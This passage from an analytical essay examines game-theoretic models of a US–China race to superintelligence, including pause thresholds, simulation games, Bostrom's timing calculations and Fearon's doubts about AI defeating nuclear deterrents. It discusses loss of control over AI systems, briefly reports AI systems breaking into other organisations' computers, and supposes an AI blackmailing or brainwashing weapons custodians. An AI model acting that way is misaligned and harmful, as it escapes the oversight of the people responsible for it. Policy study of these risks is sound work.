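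Root then introduces "wonder weapons" that might follow a breakthrough in AGI, lets the countries play repeatedly and allows preemptive strikes. He adds these one at a time, and each makes the rivalry more intense. The two RAND papers therefore differ on whether repeated play helps, so an official can't assume that both sides will learn to cooperate over a long rivalry. Root finds conditions that could support cooperation only in his last extension, which adds risks that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse, misalignment (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) and the spread of dangerous systems. The cooperation would be on nonproliferation, which might mean keeping the technology from others without slowing either country down.

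In both papers, cooperation becomes possible when a danger to both countries grows large enough to outweigh the advantage of being ahead.

### When would each country pause?

Roussel and colleagues calculate how large that danger has to be in a model with two countries, a leader and a follower, each of which can race or pause. Four quantities determine what the countries do.

The capability gap measures how far ahead the leader is. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where coming second is as good as coming first, to 1, where the winner takes everything. C is the harm from losing control of a superintelligence, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. The last quantity, uncertainty, determines how random the result of the race is, and so how often the weaker country wins. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations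 one of the two countries always builds it.

A country that wins safely scores 1, and a country that loses to a safe winner scores 1 − W. If the winner loses control of its AI, both score −C. When W and C are both 1, complete defeat scores 0 and catastrophe scores −1, so catastrophe is as far below defeat as defeat is below victory.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, while a winner that paused always keeps control. The 15 per cent is a judgement based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, which don't measure that chance. The median estimate of the risk of extinction is often around 5 per cent, and in one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction.

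The probability that a country wins if both make the same choice is P. For the leader, this is 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/uncertainty)), and for the follower it is whatever remains. Racing against a rival that has paused improves a country's odds by an amount that depends on B, which is 0.15 divided by the uncertainty. Each country then has two thresholds:

- It pauses if its rival pauses once C reaches W × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) / 0.15 − 1.
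- It pauses even if its rival races once C reaches 0.85 × W × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) / 0.15 − 1.

Roussel and colleagues use these thresholds to divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Preemption, both countries race. In Trust, there are two stable outcomes, one in which both pause and one in which both race. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. In Safe Harmony, both pause.

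If the winner takes everything, uncertainty is 0.2 and the countries are level, each will join a mutual pause once C reaches about 0.76, and will pause whatever its rival does once C reaches about 2.16. Between those values, they are in a trust dilemma.

With a gap of 0.2, the leader would win an even contest 73 per cent of the time. It joins a mutual pause even if C is 0, and it pauses whatever the follower does once C reaches about 0.70. The follower joins a mutual pause only once C reaches about 1.57, and it pauses whatever the leader does only once C reaches about 3.63. The table shows what happens at four values of C.

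| Cost of losing control (C) | Countries level | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 1 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 4 | Both pause | Both pause |

The follower is more reluctant to pause than the leader because it gains more by racing and adds less risk. If the leader has paused, the follower can raise its chance of winning from 27 to 44 per cent by racing. This adds a chance of less than 7 per cent that control is lost, because the follower will probably still lose the race. If the follower has paused, the leader can raise its chance of winning from 73 to 85 per cent by racing, which adds a chance of nearly 13 per cent that control is lost.

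So the follower's beliefs about the danger matter most in this model. If the United States is the leader, those are the beliefs of decision-makers in Beijing. Once the gap is 0.2, the leader pauses whether it believes C is 1 or 2, but convincing the follower that C is 2 instead of 1 changes the outcome from Subversion to a mutual pause.

Roussel and colleagues offer evidence about beliefs, but little of it bears on this point. They argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, and cite open letters, polls of Americans, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, a British summit and a network of safety institutes. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies. They also give both countries the same value of C and leave differences in belief for later work, so using the thresholds to compare Washington's beliefs with Beijing's goes beyond their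 analysis.

Trust also matters less in an unequal race. In this example, no trust dilemma remains once the gap passes about 0.12, or once the leader would win an even contest more than 64 per cent of the time. Past that point, any danger great enough to make the follower accept a mutual pause is also great enough to make the leader pause whatever the follower does. The follower then knows what the leader will do and only has to decide whether racing is worth the risk. Katzke and Futerman's description of two countries that would both stop if they could trust each other therefore fits a close race better than an unequal one.

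### How much the assumptions matter

The thresholds depend heavily on the model's assumptions. If the winner's advantage fell from 1 to 0.7, two level countries would join a mutual pause once C reached about 0.23, instead of 0.76. If the winner still took everything but uncertainty halved to 0.1, they would join only once C reached 1.59, and each would pause while its rival kept racing only once C reached about 8.86. With less uncertainty, a small lead is more likely to decide the winner, so both countries have more reason to keep racing.

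In the equations, the 15 per cent is the chance that a racing winner loses control, but it also determines how much faster racing makes a country. With a risk of 5 per cent, racing would be less dangerous but would also give less of an advantage, and the threshold for a mutual pause between evenly matched countries would rise only to about 1.2. If the risk were 5 per cent but racing gave the same boost as before, the threshold would be about 4.3. A government that believes it can go much faster at little extra risk is therefore far harder to persuade to pause than it would be under the original figures.

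A leader that pauses also gives up surprisingly little. When the gap is 0.2, it still wins 56 per cent of the time against a follower that races. A country that had really stopped building superintelligence couldn't sustain those odds for long. Roussel and colleagues define a pause as a temporary halt for safety, so the numbers make most sense if the leader soon resumes development, having removed the danger and lost some of its lead. They are of little use for judging a ban that might last for decades.

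Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications in their model. Each country chooses only once, although a real government could pause now and race later. The contest ends when someone builds superintelligence, so the loser can't cause a catastrophe by finishing its own system afterwards. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker, although an American president has to consider elections. The researchers expect that adding more countries would make a pause harder to sustain, and that greater uncertainty about who is ahead would make it easier.

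### The gain from restraint is an assumption

These models can't settle whether mutual restraint is a Pareto improvement, because their authors build that in. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two countries that pause have the same chances of winning as two countries that race, and the prize is just as large. All that changes is that the 15 per cent risk disappears. Mutual pausing is therefore better than mutual racing for each country by

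0.15 × (its expected share of the prize + C).

The model's payoffs imply that both countries do better if both pause than if both race, though the paper doesn't spell this out. This holds whenever each has some chance of a prize and losing control is at least as bad as losing the race, so that C, the extra harm from losing control, is zero or more. If the two countries are level, the winner takes everything and C is 1, each scores 0.5 when both pause and 0.275 when both race. Under these conditions, the game cannot be a Deadlock, in which both countries prefer racing to a mutual pause.

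The one-shot game by Abraham and colleagues works in the same way. The payoffs from mutual restraint and mutual acceleration differ only by c, so each country gains exactly c from mutual restraint. Abraham and colleagues mention that c could be negative, in which case both countries would prefer to accelerate, but they dismiss this as implausible. Katzke and Futerman argue for their ranking at length, but the 10 and the 1 in their table are based on that argument, so they aren't a test of it.

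A government might disagree because a pause delays benefits it wants, and neither model counts that loss. If a pause deprived each of the two level countries of growth and medicine worth more than 0.225, they would prefer to race together, even with C at 1. The repeated version of the RAND game can account for such benefits. In the earlier example, where mutual acceleration earned each country an extra point per round, both would be better off accelerating if the shared cost was below 9.

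These models mainly test when self-interest would keep both countries to an agreement on restraint. Their results undermine the common claim that a country will always want to break an agreement that its rival keeps. Because the models assume that both countries would gain from restraint, they provide much less evidence about whether restraint is worthwhile.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

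Critics of a moratorium usually assume that it is. A simple model shows when they are right. In the model, a country that holds back gives up the prize. A world in which nobody builds superintelligence is worth 0, victory 1, defeat −1 and catastrophe −9. Whoever builds superintelligence has the same chance of losing control of it, and two racing countries are equally likely to win.

If its rival holds back, a country does equally well by building or holding back when its risk of losing control of its system is 10 per cent, as in the earlier case of a country with a 90 per cent chance of control. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is below 10 per cent and a trust dilemma when it is above.

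The threshold depends only on how bad catastrophe would be relative to how good victory would be. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad as victory is good, a 1 per cent risk is enough to create a trust dilemma. If catastrophe is only as bad as victory is good, the risk has to exceed 50 per cent. So someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can still believe that an agreement could be stable, if they think extinction would be far worse than victory would be good.

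The severity of defeat, which people who favour racing talk about most, doesn't affect this threshold, because a country can't be beaten by a rival that isn't building anything. It does affect how confident each country must be in the other's restraint, because the rival might cheat. With a 20 per cent risk of losing control, each country in the example should hold back if it is more than 44 per cent confident that the other will. If defeat scored −5 instead of −1, it would need to be more than 71 per cent confident. They would still be in a trust dilemma, but they would need better inspections.

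Some people object that victory could be as good as catastrophe would be bad, because the winner might shape the whole future of civilisation. A leader might also hope that superintelligence would cure ageing in time to save his own life. Anyone who values victory that highly is in a prisoner's dilemma unless the risk of catastrophe is very large.

Defeat might also be fairly mild, particularly if the rival shares many of the loser's values or has no wish to destroy anyone. If defeat scores −0.5, both countries are in deadlock when the risk of losing control is below about 2.7 per cent. The two countries' preferences may differ if one is a strong favourite. If defeat scores −1 again and one country has a 75 per cent chance of winning, that country is in deadlock when the risk is below about 5.3 per cent, while the weaker country would prefer that both stopped.

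Another objection, which favors restraint, is that the model includes only the danger from the winner's system. If the loser's system could also escape control, a country that joined a race would add to the danger. If that risk were high enough, the country might do better to hold back even while its rival went ahead, as in Safe Harmony.

All of this also assumes that both governments estimate the risk similarly. If the United States puts it at 20 per cent and China at 2 per cent, the United States is in a trust dilemma and China is in a prisoner's dilemma. China would then break an agreement that it expected the United States to keep, and the United States, knowing this, would have no reason to sign one.

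### Playing the race as a game

Instead of using equations, simulation games have people play governments and companies, and a facilitator decides what follows from their choices. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what the facilitators of one such game, Intelligence Rising, learned from running it 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024.

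In the basic design, two teams play governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. Each team has a budget and three kinds of power: military, cyber and soft (influence). Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI technologies. Teams commit to their choices without seeing the others', and can keep some of their own secret. The research aims at "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a roll of the dice helps decide whether it is safe.

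Most races ended badly or came down to luck. Several teams often reached the finish on the last turn, and each then had to roll to see whether its system was safe. If any system was unsafe, the game ended badly. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader, usually with cyberattacks but sometimes with conventional forces. A few games included the use of nuclear weapons. Theft was so common that a team could lead for hours and then find that a rival had copied its work.

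Teams rarely reached agreements. The two governments often began negotiating near the end of a game, but under time pressure they usually failed to agree on terms. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, facilitators could ask each party in secret whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with a large research programme chose to cheat. In almost every game, the facilitator also offered the team about to deploy its system a chance to delay for safety. No team accepted because of an imminent safety concern, although many players knew the dangers well and had been warning the others about them.

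Games went better when the governments cooperated early, or when players paused before reaching the most advanced systems to check that those systems were safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that such caution may be less realistic. They also came to favour an agreement that would protect each government's autonomy whoever finished first, but they don't know how anyone could make the winner keep such a promise. In the terms used by Roussel and colleagues, the agreement would reduce the winner's advantage, so a follower would have less to fear and less reason to attack.

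The 43 games should not be counted as 43 pieces of evidence about what governments would do. The designers gave the teams victory conditions, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, so players had a reason to race from the start. As in any war game, they also faced no real consequences. The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, partly to make players consider rapid change, but later thought the pace had been more accurate than they intended.

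The record is thin too. The three main facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of many actions themselves and then wrote the paper with a colleague who organised their recollections. One purpose of the exercise was to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. The facilitators filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games. No comparison group played under different rules, so it is unknown whether a less competitive design would have produced more agreements. The games are better at revealing possibilities that a simple model omits, such as last-minute theft or an agreement collapsing after an American election, than at showing how likely they are.

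The players acting as China's leaders took safety at least as seriously as those acting as America's, and often more consistently. But most of the players came from Europe and North America, so the finding shows how educated Westerners imagine the Chinese government, and nobody checked the players' behavior against the real government's. If China's leaders did behave this way, it would be encouraging, because much depends on the follower in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

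## The case that restraint would leave a country worse off

Critics of restraint think countries could lose a great deal by waiting, whereas in the models they lose nothing. Some worry that the United States would lose its lead, and others that people would die before better medicine arrived. Sarah Kreps thinks a slower pace could make war more likely. A critic in Beijing might object that a halt would keep China in second place.

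### Could the leader spend its lead on safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks the United States should first get well ahead and then slow down. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he accepts that superintelligence will be hard to control. He expects some of the worst danger during an intelligence explosion, when a developer might have to stop for six months to check its systems, or move much of its computing power into safety research. It can do so only if its rival is far enough behind.

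A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months and still be a year and a half ahead. Aschenbrenner thinks a country with a two-month lead would have no margin for safety and would almost certainly rush. He agrees with supporters of restraint that a close race is extremely dangerous, but he wants to end it by widening the gap.

Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* describes a similar proposal that Dario Amodei made in 2024, in which a coalition of democracies would gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported its strategy.

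Aschenbrenner also wants an agreement with China, but only after the United States has effectively won. As a precedent, he cites the nuclear age, when the United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear power in exchange for a nonproliferation regime backed by American military strength.

The history is less encouraging than he suggests. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it offered to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. By the time the two countries agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, the United States had lost its monopoly, each country could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else.

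The plan also needs a much longer lead than the United States has. If China is about seven months behind, a six-month stop would leave the United States one month ahead. Aschenbrenner would presumably say this is why the United States should protect its secrets and widen the gap. He warned in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms or a finished model, which would erase even a large technical lead.

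Katzke and Futerman argue that China would have more reason to attack if security improved and the American lead grew. Aschenbrenner also writes in a note that countries would have a big incentive to disable enemy computing clusters before the leader pulled away for good. He hopes his deal would prevent a last-ditch attack, but China would have to believe that the United States would keep its word even once it could safely break it.

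The leading country also might not use its lead to improve safety, because its own companies compete with each other. If several American companies were within weeks of each other, one that stopped for six months would fall behind its American competitors long before a Chinese company caught up. Miles Brundage points out in the Perry World House collection that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their 2025 safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. He adds that companies had sometimes held back finished models for many months, but by 2025 outside testing typically took days or weeks.

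A government could force all its companies to stop together. Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest if Washington is willing to do that but can't get China to join. If China joined, the United States could take the same six months without using up its lead.

### What delay would cost

Another objection is that slower progress would hurt people in both countries, even if both governments kept their promises. AEI's *Stop the AI Pause*, an April 2023 response to that year's call for a pause, describes research at the Cleveland Clinic on using AI to detect strokes and cancers early and to treat Alzheimer's disease. A pause might delay these advances or prevent some of them. In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes the broader argument that a ban would halt scientific progress.

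A ban on superintelligence would still allow the use of today's AI, which ITIF says is already driving breakthroughs in medicine and materials science. Hospitals could also keep improving specialised tools. People would lose only the additional benefits of much more capable systems.

But those benefits might be enormous. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 62 million people die every year. If superintelligence could cure ageing and most diseases, many people who died during a pause would have lived if development had continued.

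Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching then increases life expectancy as long as

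(1 − risk of failure) × 1,400 > 40.

That holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. The threshold is so high because the calculation assumes superintelligence would make lives very long. If it added only 20 years of life, for a total of 60, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent.

By his general formula, launching improves people's prospects if the risk is below 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀), where m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after a successful launch. If life also became twice as good, the threshold in the 60-year case would rise from 33 to 67 per cent.

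### How risky must it be before waiting pays?

Few supporters of a pause want to give up superintelligence forever, so the 97 per cent figure has little bearing on most of their proposals. It is more useful to compare launching now with launching after more safety research. Bostrom models this choice too, and his figures of 40 and 1,400 years can be used to illustrate it.

Suppose that superintelligence is ready and has a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone. A year of safety research would cut that risk by a tenth, to 27 per cent. Launching now gives people an average of 0.70 × 1,400, or 980, more years of life. If they wait, about 2.5 per cent of them die during the year, and the survivors have a 73 per cent chance of a successful launch. That gives an average of 0.975 × 0.73 × 1,400, or about 996 years, plus roughly one year for the wait itself. Waiting therefore adds an average of about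 17 years of life per person.

If the risk is 10 per cent, waiting would reduce it by only one percentage point, which doesn't make up for the deaths in the meantime, so launching now would be better, also by about 17 years. The two choices are equal when the risk is about 20 per cent. The table shows how this threshold depends on the pace of safety research.

| Share of the remaining risk that a year of research removes | Waiting a year pays if the risk is above |
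|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 70 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 5 per cent |

On these terms, a pause is hard to justify if researchers learn almost nothing during it, even if the danger is great, but it can be worthwhile against a fairly small danger if they learn a lot.

The same assumptions imply a limit on how long to wait. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about four and a half years when the starting risk is 30 per cent and about nine years when it is 50 per cent. At the 15 per cent that Roussel and colleagues use, the best delay is zero. Bostrom's fuller model gives similar results, with a best delay of usually less than ten years unless the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow.

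Some proposed delays are much longer. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, which would be a ten-year delay if it would otherwise arrive in 2030. Assuming research removes a tenth of the risk each year, a ten-year delay would be better than no delay if the starting risk were above about 30 per cent. It would be the best length only if the starting risk were about 53 per cent.

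Bostrom thinks it would often be best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, when researchers would have the most relevant systems to study. That timing would make an agreement between rivals harder to keep, because each would be close to full deployment during the pause and would gain most by cheating then.

### Whose lives count?

These results depend on Bostrom's moral choice to count only the interests of people already alive, which leaves out the future generations who would never exist if humanity died out. In an introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he tells readers not to dwell too much on the exact numbers, and says that a full assessment would have to include other factors. Responding to critics, he said his approach might be part of a more plausible view, but that he wouldn't argue it was the correct one.

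How long a government should wait depends heavily on what it values. If it cares only about whether humanity survives, deaths from old age don't count against waiting, but other threats to humanity do. Bostrom summarises a 2021 model by Binder, in which the best time to launch is when the proportional improvement in safety no longer exceeds the background risk from those other threats. If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and research removes a tenth of the AI risk each year, a government facing a 15 per cent AI risk should wait about 26 years. A government that counted only the life expectancy of living people should launch immediately.

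People alive today would also disagree about whether to wait. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low risk of death that Bostrom expects after superintelligence, so she would lose almost nothing by waiting a year, as long as the cure arrives before she is old. If safety research removed a tenth of the risk of catastrophe each year, she should want to wait even if that risk were tiny, while someone old enough to have a 10 per cent chance of dying within the year should want to wait only if it were above about 50 per cent. Averaging across people hides this conflict. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to people who are worse off shortens the best delay.

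Economic growth is a weaker reason to hurry than longer life, because people who already live comfortably have little reason to risk their lives to become richer but might risk them to live much longer. In 2024 the economist Charles Jones studied how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. As Bostrom summarises the result, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, and the society should accept much more risk if AI also reduces mortality.

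Discounting the future also weakens the case for hurrying. If people valued each later year 3 per cent less than the one before, the threshold for waiting a year in the example would fall from 20 to about 16 per cent, and the threshold for never launching would fall from 97 to about 44 per cent. Governments rarely plan centuries ahead, so the discounted figures probably better reflect how they would think about the problem.

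The most serious objection to the claim that both countries would gain from restraint is that delay would postpone the benefits of AI. This objection holds even if neither country cheats, and it applies to China as much as to the United States. To answer it, supporters of restraint have to show that the risk is high and that researchers would use the extra time well, or persuade people to give great weight to future generations.

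### If the rival cheats or catches up

The objection that gets the most attention in Washington is that China would keep developing AI if the United States slowed down. James Pethokoukis warned of this for the American Enterprise Institute in October 2025. According to Roussel and colleagues, his main evidence was that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

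Alibaba's announcement was a real change. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) summarises an NBC News article about the company's new ambitions, which challenged the common view that China cared only about practical uses of AI. But Alibaba is one company, and its $53 billion is modest by American standards. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* explains that the money covers three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Brookings adds that China is taking a different approach to AI, although some Chinese companies talk about AGI.

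Pethokoukis returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, in which he asked readers to imagine that a Chinese company had released the first powerful chatbot in late 2022. In *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), ITIF made the same point about a ban proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. ITIF says that China won't stop just because the United States does, so a ban would give Beijing a strategic advantage without removing the danger.

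These are arguments against stopping alone. To reject a mutual limit, critics also have to argue that China would break it, or that it would weaken the United States even if China obeyed.

Aschenbrenner gives a more careful argument that a country would break an agreement to limit AI. The nuclear cuts of the 1980s were stable, he says, because each superpower kept thousands of weapons, so a country that cheated by building a few hundred more couldn't disarm the other. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, since the first country to rebuild even a small arsenal could threaten everyone else. He thinks limits on AI would be more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, because a secret lead of a few months could be decisive. He also thinks a government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would understand the advantage of building it first.

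The comparison is good, but the danger depends on how close to superintelligence the two countries are when they stop. If they stop a month away, a country that cheats has to hide its work for only a month. Stopping three years away would force it to hide a much larger project for much longer, giving the other country more time to notice and restart its own. This is a reason to stop early, whereas Bostrom advises stopping late. A country that cheats also risks losing control of its own system, and in the models that risk can be enough to deter it.

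China could also catch up without cheating. Suppose that both countries agreed never to train a model above a certain level, and American companies had already reached it. Chinese companies could keep improving until they reached it too, and the American lead would disappear legally, perhaps within a year. The wording of a limit therefore decides who gives up more:

| Type of limit | Effect on the American lead | Who has more reason to object? |
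|---|---|---|
| Each country stops where it is | The lead stays | China |
| Both stop at the same level | China can catch up | United States |
| Both go half as fast | The gap in ability stays, but takes twice as long to close | China |
| Both may use the same amount of computing power | The United States can't use its larger supply | United States |

If a limit halved the pace of AI progress in both countries, for example, an eight-point US lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index would stay the same size, but China would need about 14 months instead of seven to reach the level the United States has today.

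An American official can reasonably worry about losing a lead over China, even if restraint makes both countries safer. But losing the lead would leave the United States worse off only if the lead is worth more than the reduction in danger. Being level with China at a safe level of AI might be better than being seven months ahead in a race that could kill everyone, and a lead that short may not be worth much unless it can grow.

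### Could speed calm the rivalry?

Kreps worries about the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives. In the Perry World House collection, she explains the danger through the security dilemma, an idea from the political scientist Robert Jervis. When one country builds something to protect itself, its rival can't be sure the purpose is defensive. The rival assumes the worst and arms itself, which makes the first country feel less safe. AI worsens the problem because it is hard to count.

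She thinks AGI could reduce such mistakes. Before imposing a blockade or economic sanctions, for example, a government could use AGI to forecast how its rival would interpret them and whether the crisis would spread. Governments and companies could build their own systems rather than share one, and agree on common ways of testing them and presenting their results. If the forecasts roughly agreed, leaders would be less likely to misread each other, a benefit that delaying AGI would postpone.

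Her argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long period of uncertainty to shorten. Brundage predicts in the same collection that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, speeding up would save little time and give governments less time to prepare.

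The other assumption is that countries can see enough of each other's progress to know how they compare. Kreps suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and watching energy use. Two countries could use the same measures during a pause. A race might make these measures harder to introduce, because neither side would want to reveal its progress. Kreps herself says that China might prefer secrecy, and that opening up alone could put a country at a disadvantage.

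Her historical example also weakens her argument. She points to the uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962, which led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But those crises happened after the atomic bomb had arrived, so getting the technology sooner wouldn't have avoided them. Relations became somewhat steadier after 1962, as the two governments set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and began to agree on limits.

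AGI might still help governments avoid mistakes, as Kreps hopes. It could also help them plan deceptions or find weaknesses in an enemy's defences, and there is no obvious reason to expect the peaceful uses to come first.

### Would a freeze trap the follower?

Beijing could make almost the opposite complaint to Washington's, that an American proposal for a pause looks like a way to stop China from catching up. If both countries stopped where they were, the United States would keep its better models and could run far more copies of them because it has more computing power.

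China has some reason to be suspicious of a treaty to slow AI development. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American policy came to focus on slowing Chinese progress by restricting its access to chips. A Chinese official who has spent years dealing with those restrictions might see a treaty as another attempt to slow China down. Calls for a moratorium have also come mostly from the West, and Asia Times contrasts Western worries about superintelligence with the discussion in China. All this would make it easy to call a moratorium containment, though it doesn't show that Chinese scholars see it that way.

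In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. China, which was a year away from its first test, denounced the treaty as an attempt by the existing nuclear powers to keep their monopoly. It didn't join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, long after it had built its own arsenal, and that treaty recognises it as one of five nuclear powers. If AI follows the same pattern, China might accept limits only after it has caught up.

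But a freeze could help the follower more than the leader. China isn't certain to win a race, and without a freeze it might face an American superintelligence. In the simple model used earlier, victory is worth 1, defeat −1 and a world without superintelligence 0. A country with a 27 per cent chance of winning should expect a score of −0.46 from a race, even with no danger of catastrophe. It would gain by accepting a freeze, which scores 0, while the favourite would give up an expected score of +0.46.

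The complaint is stronger against a short pause than against a lasting ban, which takes away the prize that the leader was likely to win. After a short pause, the leader restarts the race with most of its advantages, especially if it can keep building data centres in the meantime. China also has more reason to object if it expects to overtake the United States later, for example by making its own advanced chips.

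In return, the United States could offer to share safety research, give China access to the benefits of American AI or relax some restrictions on chips. Relaxing chip restrictions would probably matter most to Beijing, but it would also give China more of the computing power it would need to cheat. Smaller offers, such as a share in new medicines, would be safer for the United States but might not be enough.

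### Which objections deny that both would gain?

An objection points to deadlock only if it applies even when both countries comply. The main objections differ on this:

| Objection | Does it apply even if both comply? | Who would be worse off? |
|---|---|---|
| A lead buys time for safety | Only if the limit shrinks the lead and the race later resumes | United States |
| Delay costs lives and growth | Yes, if the danger is too small or safety research too slow | Both |
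| The rival would cheat | No | The country that complies |
| The rival would catch up legally | Yes, if the lead is worth more than the added safety | United States |
| Speed would reduce uncertainty | Yes, if the limit leaves both guessing for longer | Both |
| A freeze keeps the follower behind | Yes, if the follower has a good enough chance of overtaking | China |

Fear of cheating is therefore the only objection in the table that doesn't apply to a limit both countries keep, but it can still be a good reason to refuse to sign. In the simple model, suppose again that catastrophe is worth −9 and each developer has a 20 per cent risk of losing control. Two evenly matched countries would each score −1.8 in a race and 0 if neither built superintelligence. A country that complied while its rival cheated would score −2.6. A country should therefore prefer signing to racing if it thinks its rival's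 chance of cheating is below about 69 per cent.

If the risk of losing control were only 5 per cent, the race would score −0.45 and being cheated −1.4. The country should then refuse to sign if it thought the chance of being cheated was above about 32 per cent. Someone who sees less danger in the technology needs more trust in the rival before signing, even though both countries would still gain from an agreement they both kept.

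## How much coming first is worth, and how likely loss of control is

The models depend largely on how much better it is to come first than second, and on how likely the winner is to lose control of its system. Nobody can yet measure either. Arguments about the value of coming first draw mostly on knowledge of nuclear weapons and the pace of AI research. The evidence on loss of control includes surveys of researchers and, since the summer of 2026, several cases in which AI systems broke into other organisations' computers.

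### Could superintelligence defeat a nuclear deterrent?

The argument that coming first would give a state a decisive advantage starts with an intelligence explosion, which might speed up every kind of technology. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that, unless countries agree to slow down, the world is likely to make a century of technological progress in a decade. If one state had an intelligence explosion first, its rival's weapons might soon be decades out of date.

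The rival could still destroy the winner's cities, so the winner would also have to neutralise the rival's nuclear deterrent. It might use AI to find every submarine and mobile missile launcher and destroy them in a surprise attack. Or it might build a missile defence that let nothing through, or break into the rival's command system and block the order to launch.

James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the Perry World House collection, doubts that any of this would work reliably. He argues that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but hasn't been able to make it disarm. Fearon expects AI-driven economic growth to make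 just as little difference against a nuclear power.

A surprise attack is hard because so much has to go right at once. If a country has 300 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest, the chance of destroying all 300 is only about 5 per cent. Even if the attacker's chance against each weapon rises to 99.9 per cent, it has about a one-in-four chance of missing at least one. Fearon adds that the attacker couldn't know these percentages, because it can't rehearse the attack. AI could run better simulations, but nobody could check them against a real case. The defender could also use decoys to make the attack harder.

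This calculation overstates the defender's safety because it assumes that each weapon would fail independently. A flaw in the command system might disable many weapons at once, which makes a cyberattack more worrying than a hunt for submarines. Fearon replies that such an attack would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government. The defender could also isolate its nuclear systems more strictly from outside networks and protect its radio links with codes printed on paper.

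He thinks missile defence is even less promising. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state that couldn't get a missile through might smuggle a bomb into a port instead. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, China could keep missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, where no enemy could hunt them.

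Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, although he suspects that nuclear war might not be among the five worst problems in that case. He also accepts that AI could weaken a deterrent until the defender adapted, and that it could matter in a conventional war. For example, China might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

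Rendall and colleagues object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because it is hard to imagine, though that doesn't make it improbable. They suggest that people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. That is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives a government little reason to race. Fearon points out that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, no safeguard would be strong enough for people to trust their own leaders with it. The rational policy would be to stop everyone from building it.

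Fearon's case is weakest on timing, because countermeasures such as building submarines or replacing a command network take years, and an intelligence explosion might take months. His argument is much stronger if governments start strengthening their deterrents now. China has more reason to do this than the United States, because its arsenal is far smaller.

### How long would a lead last?

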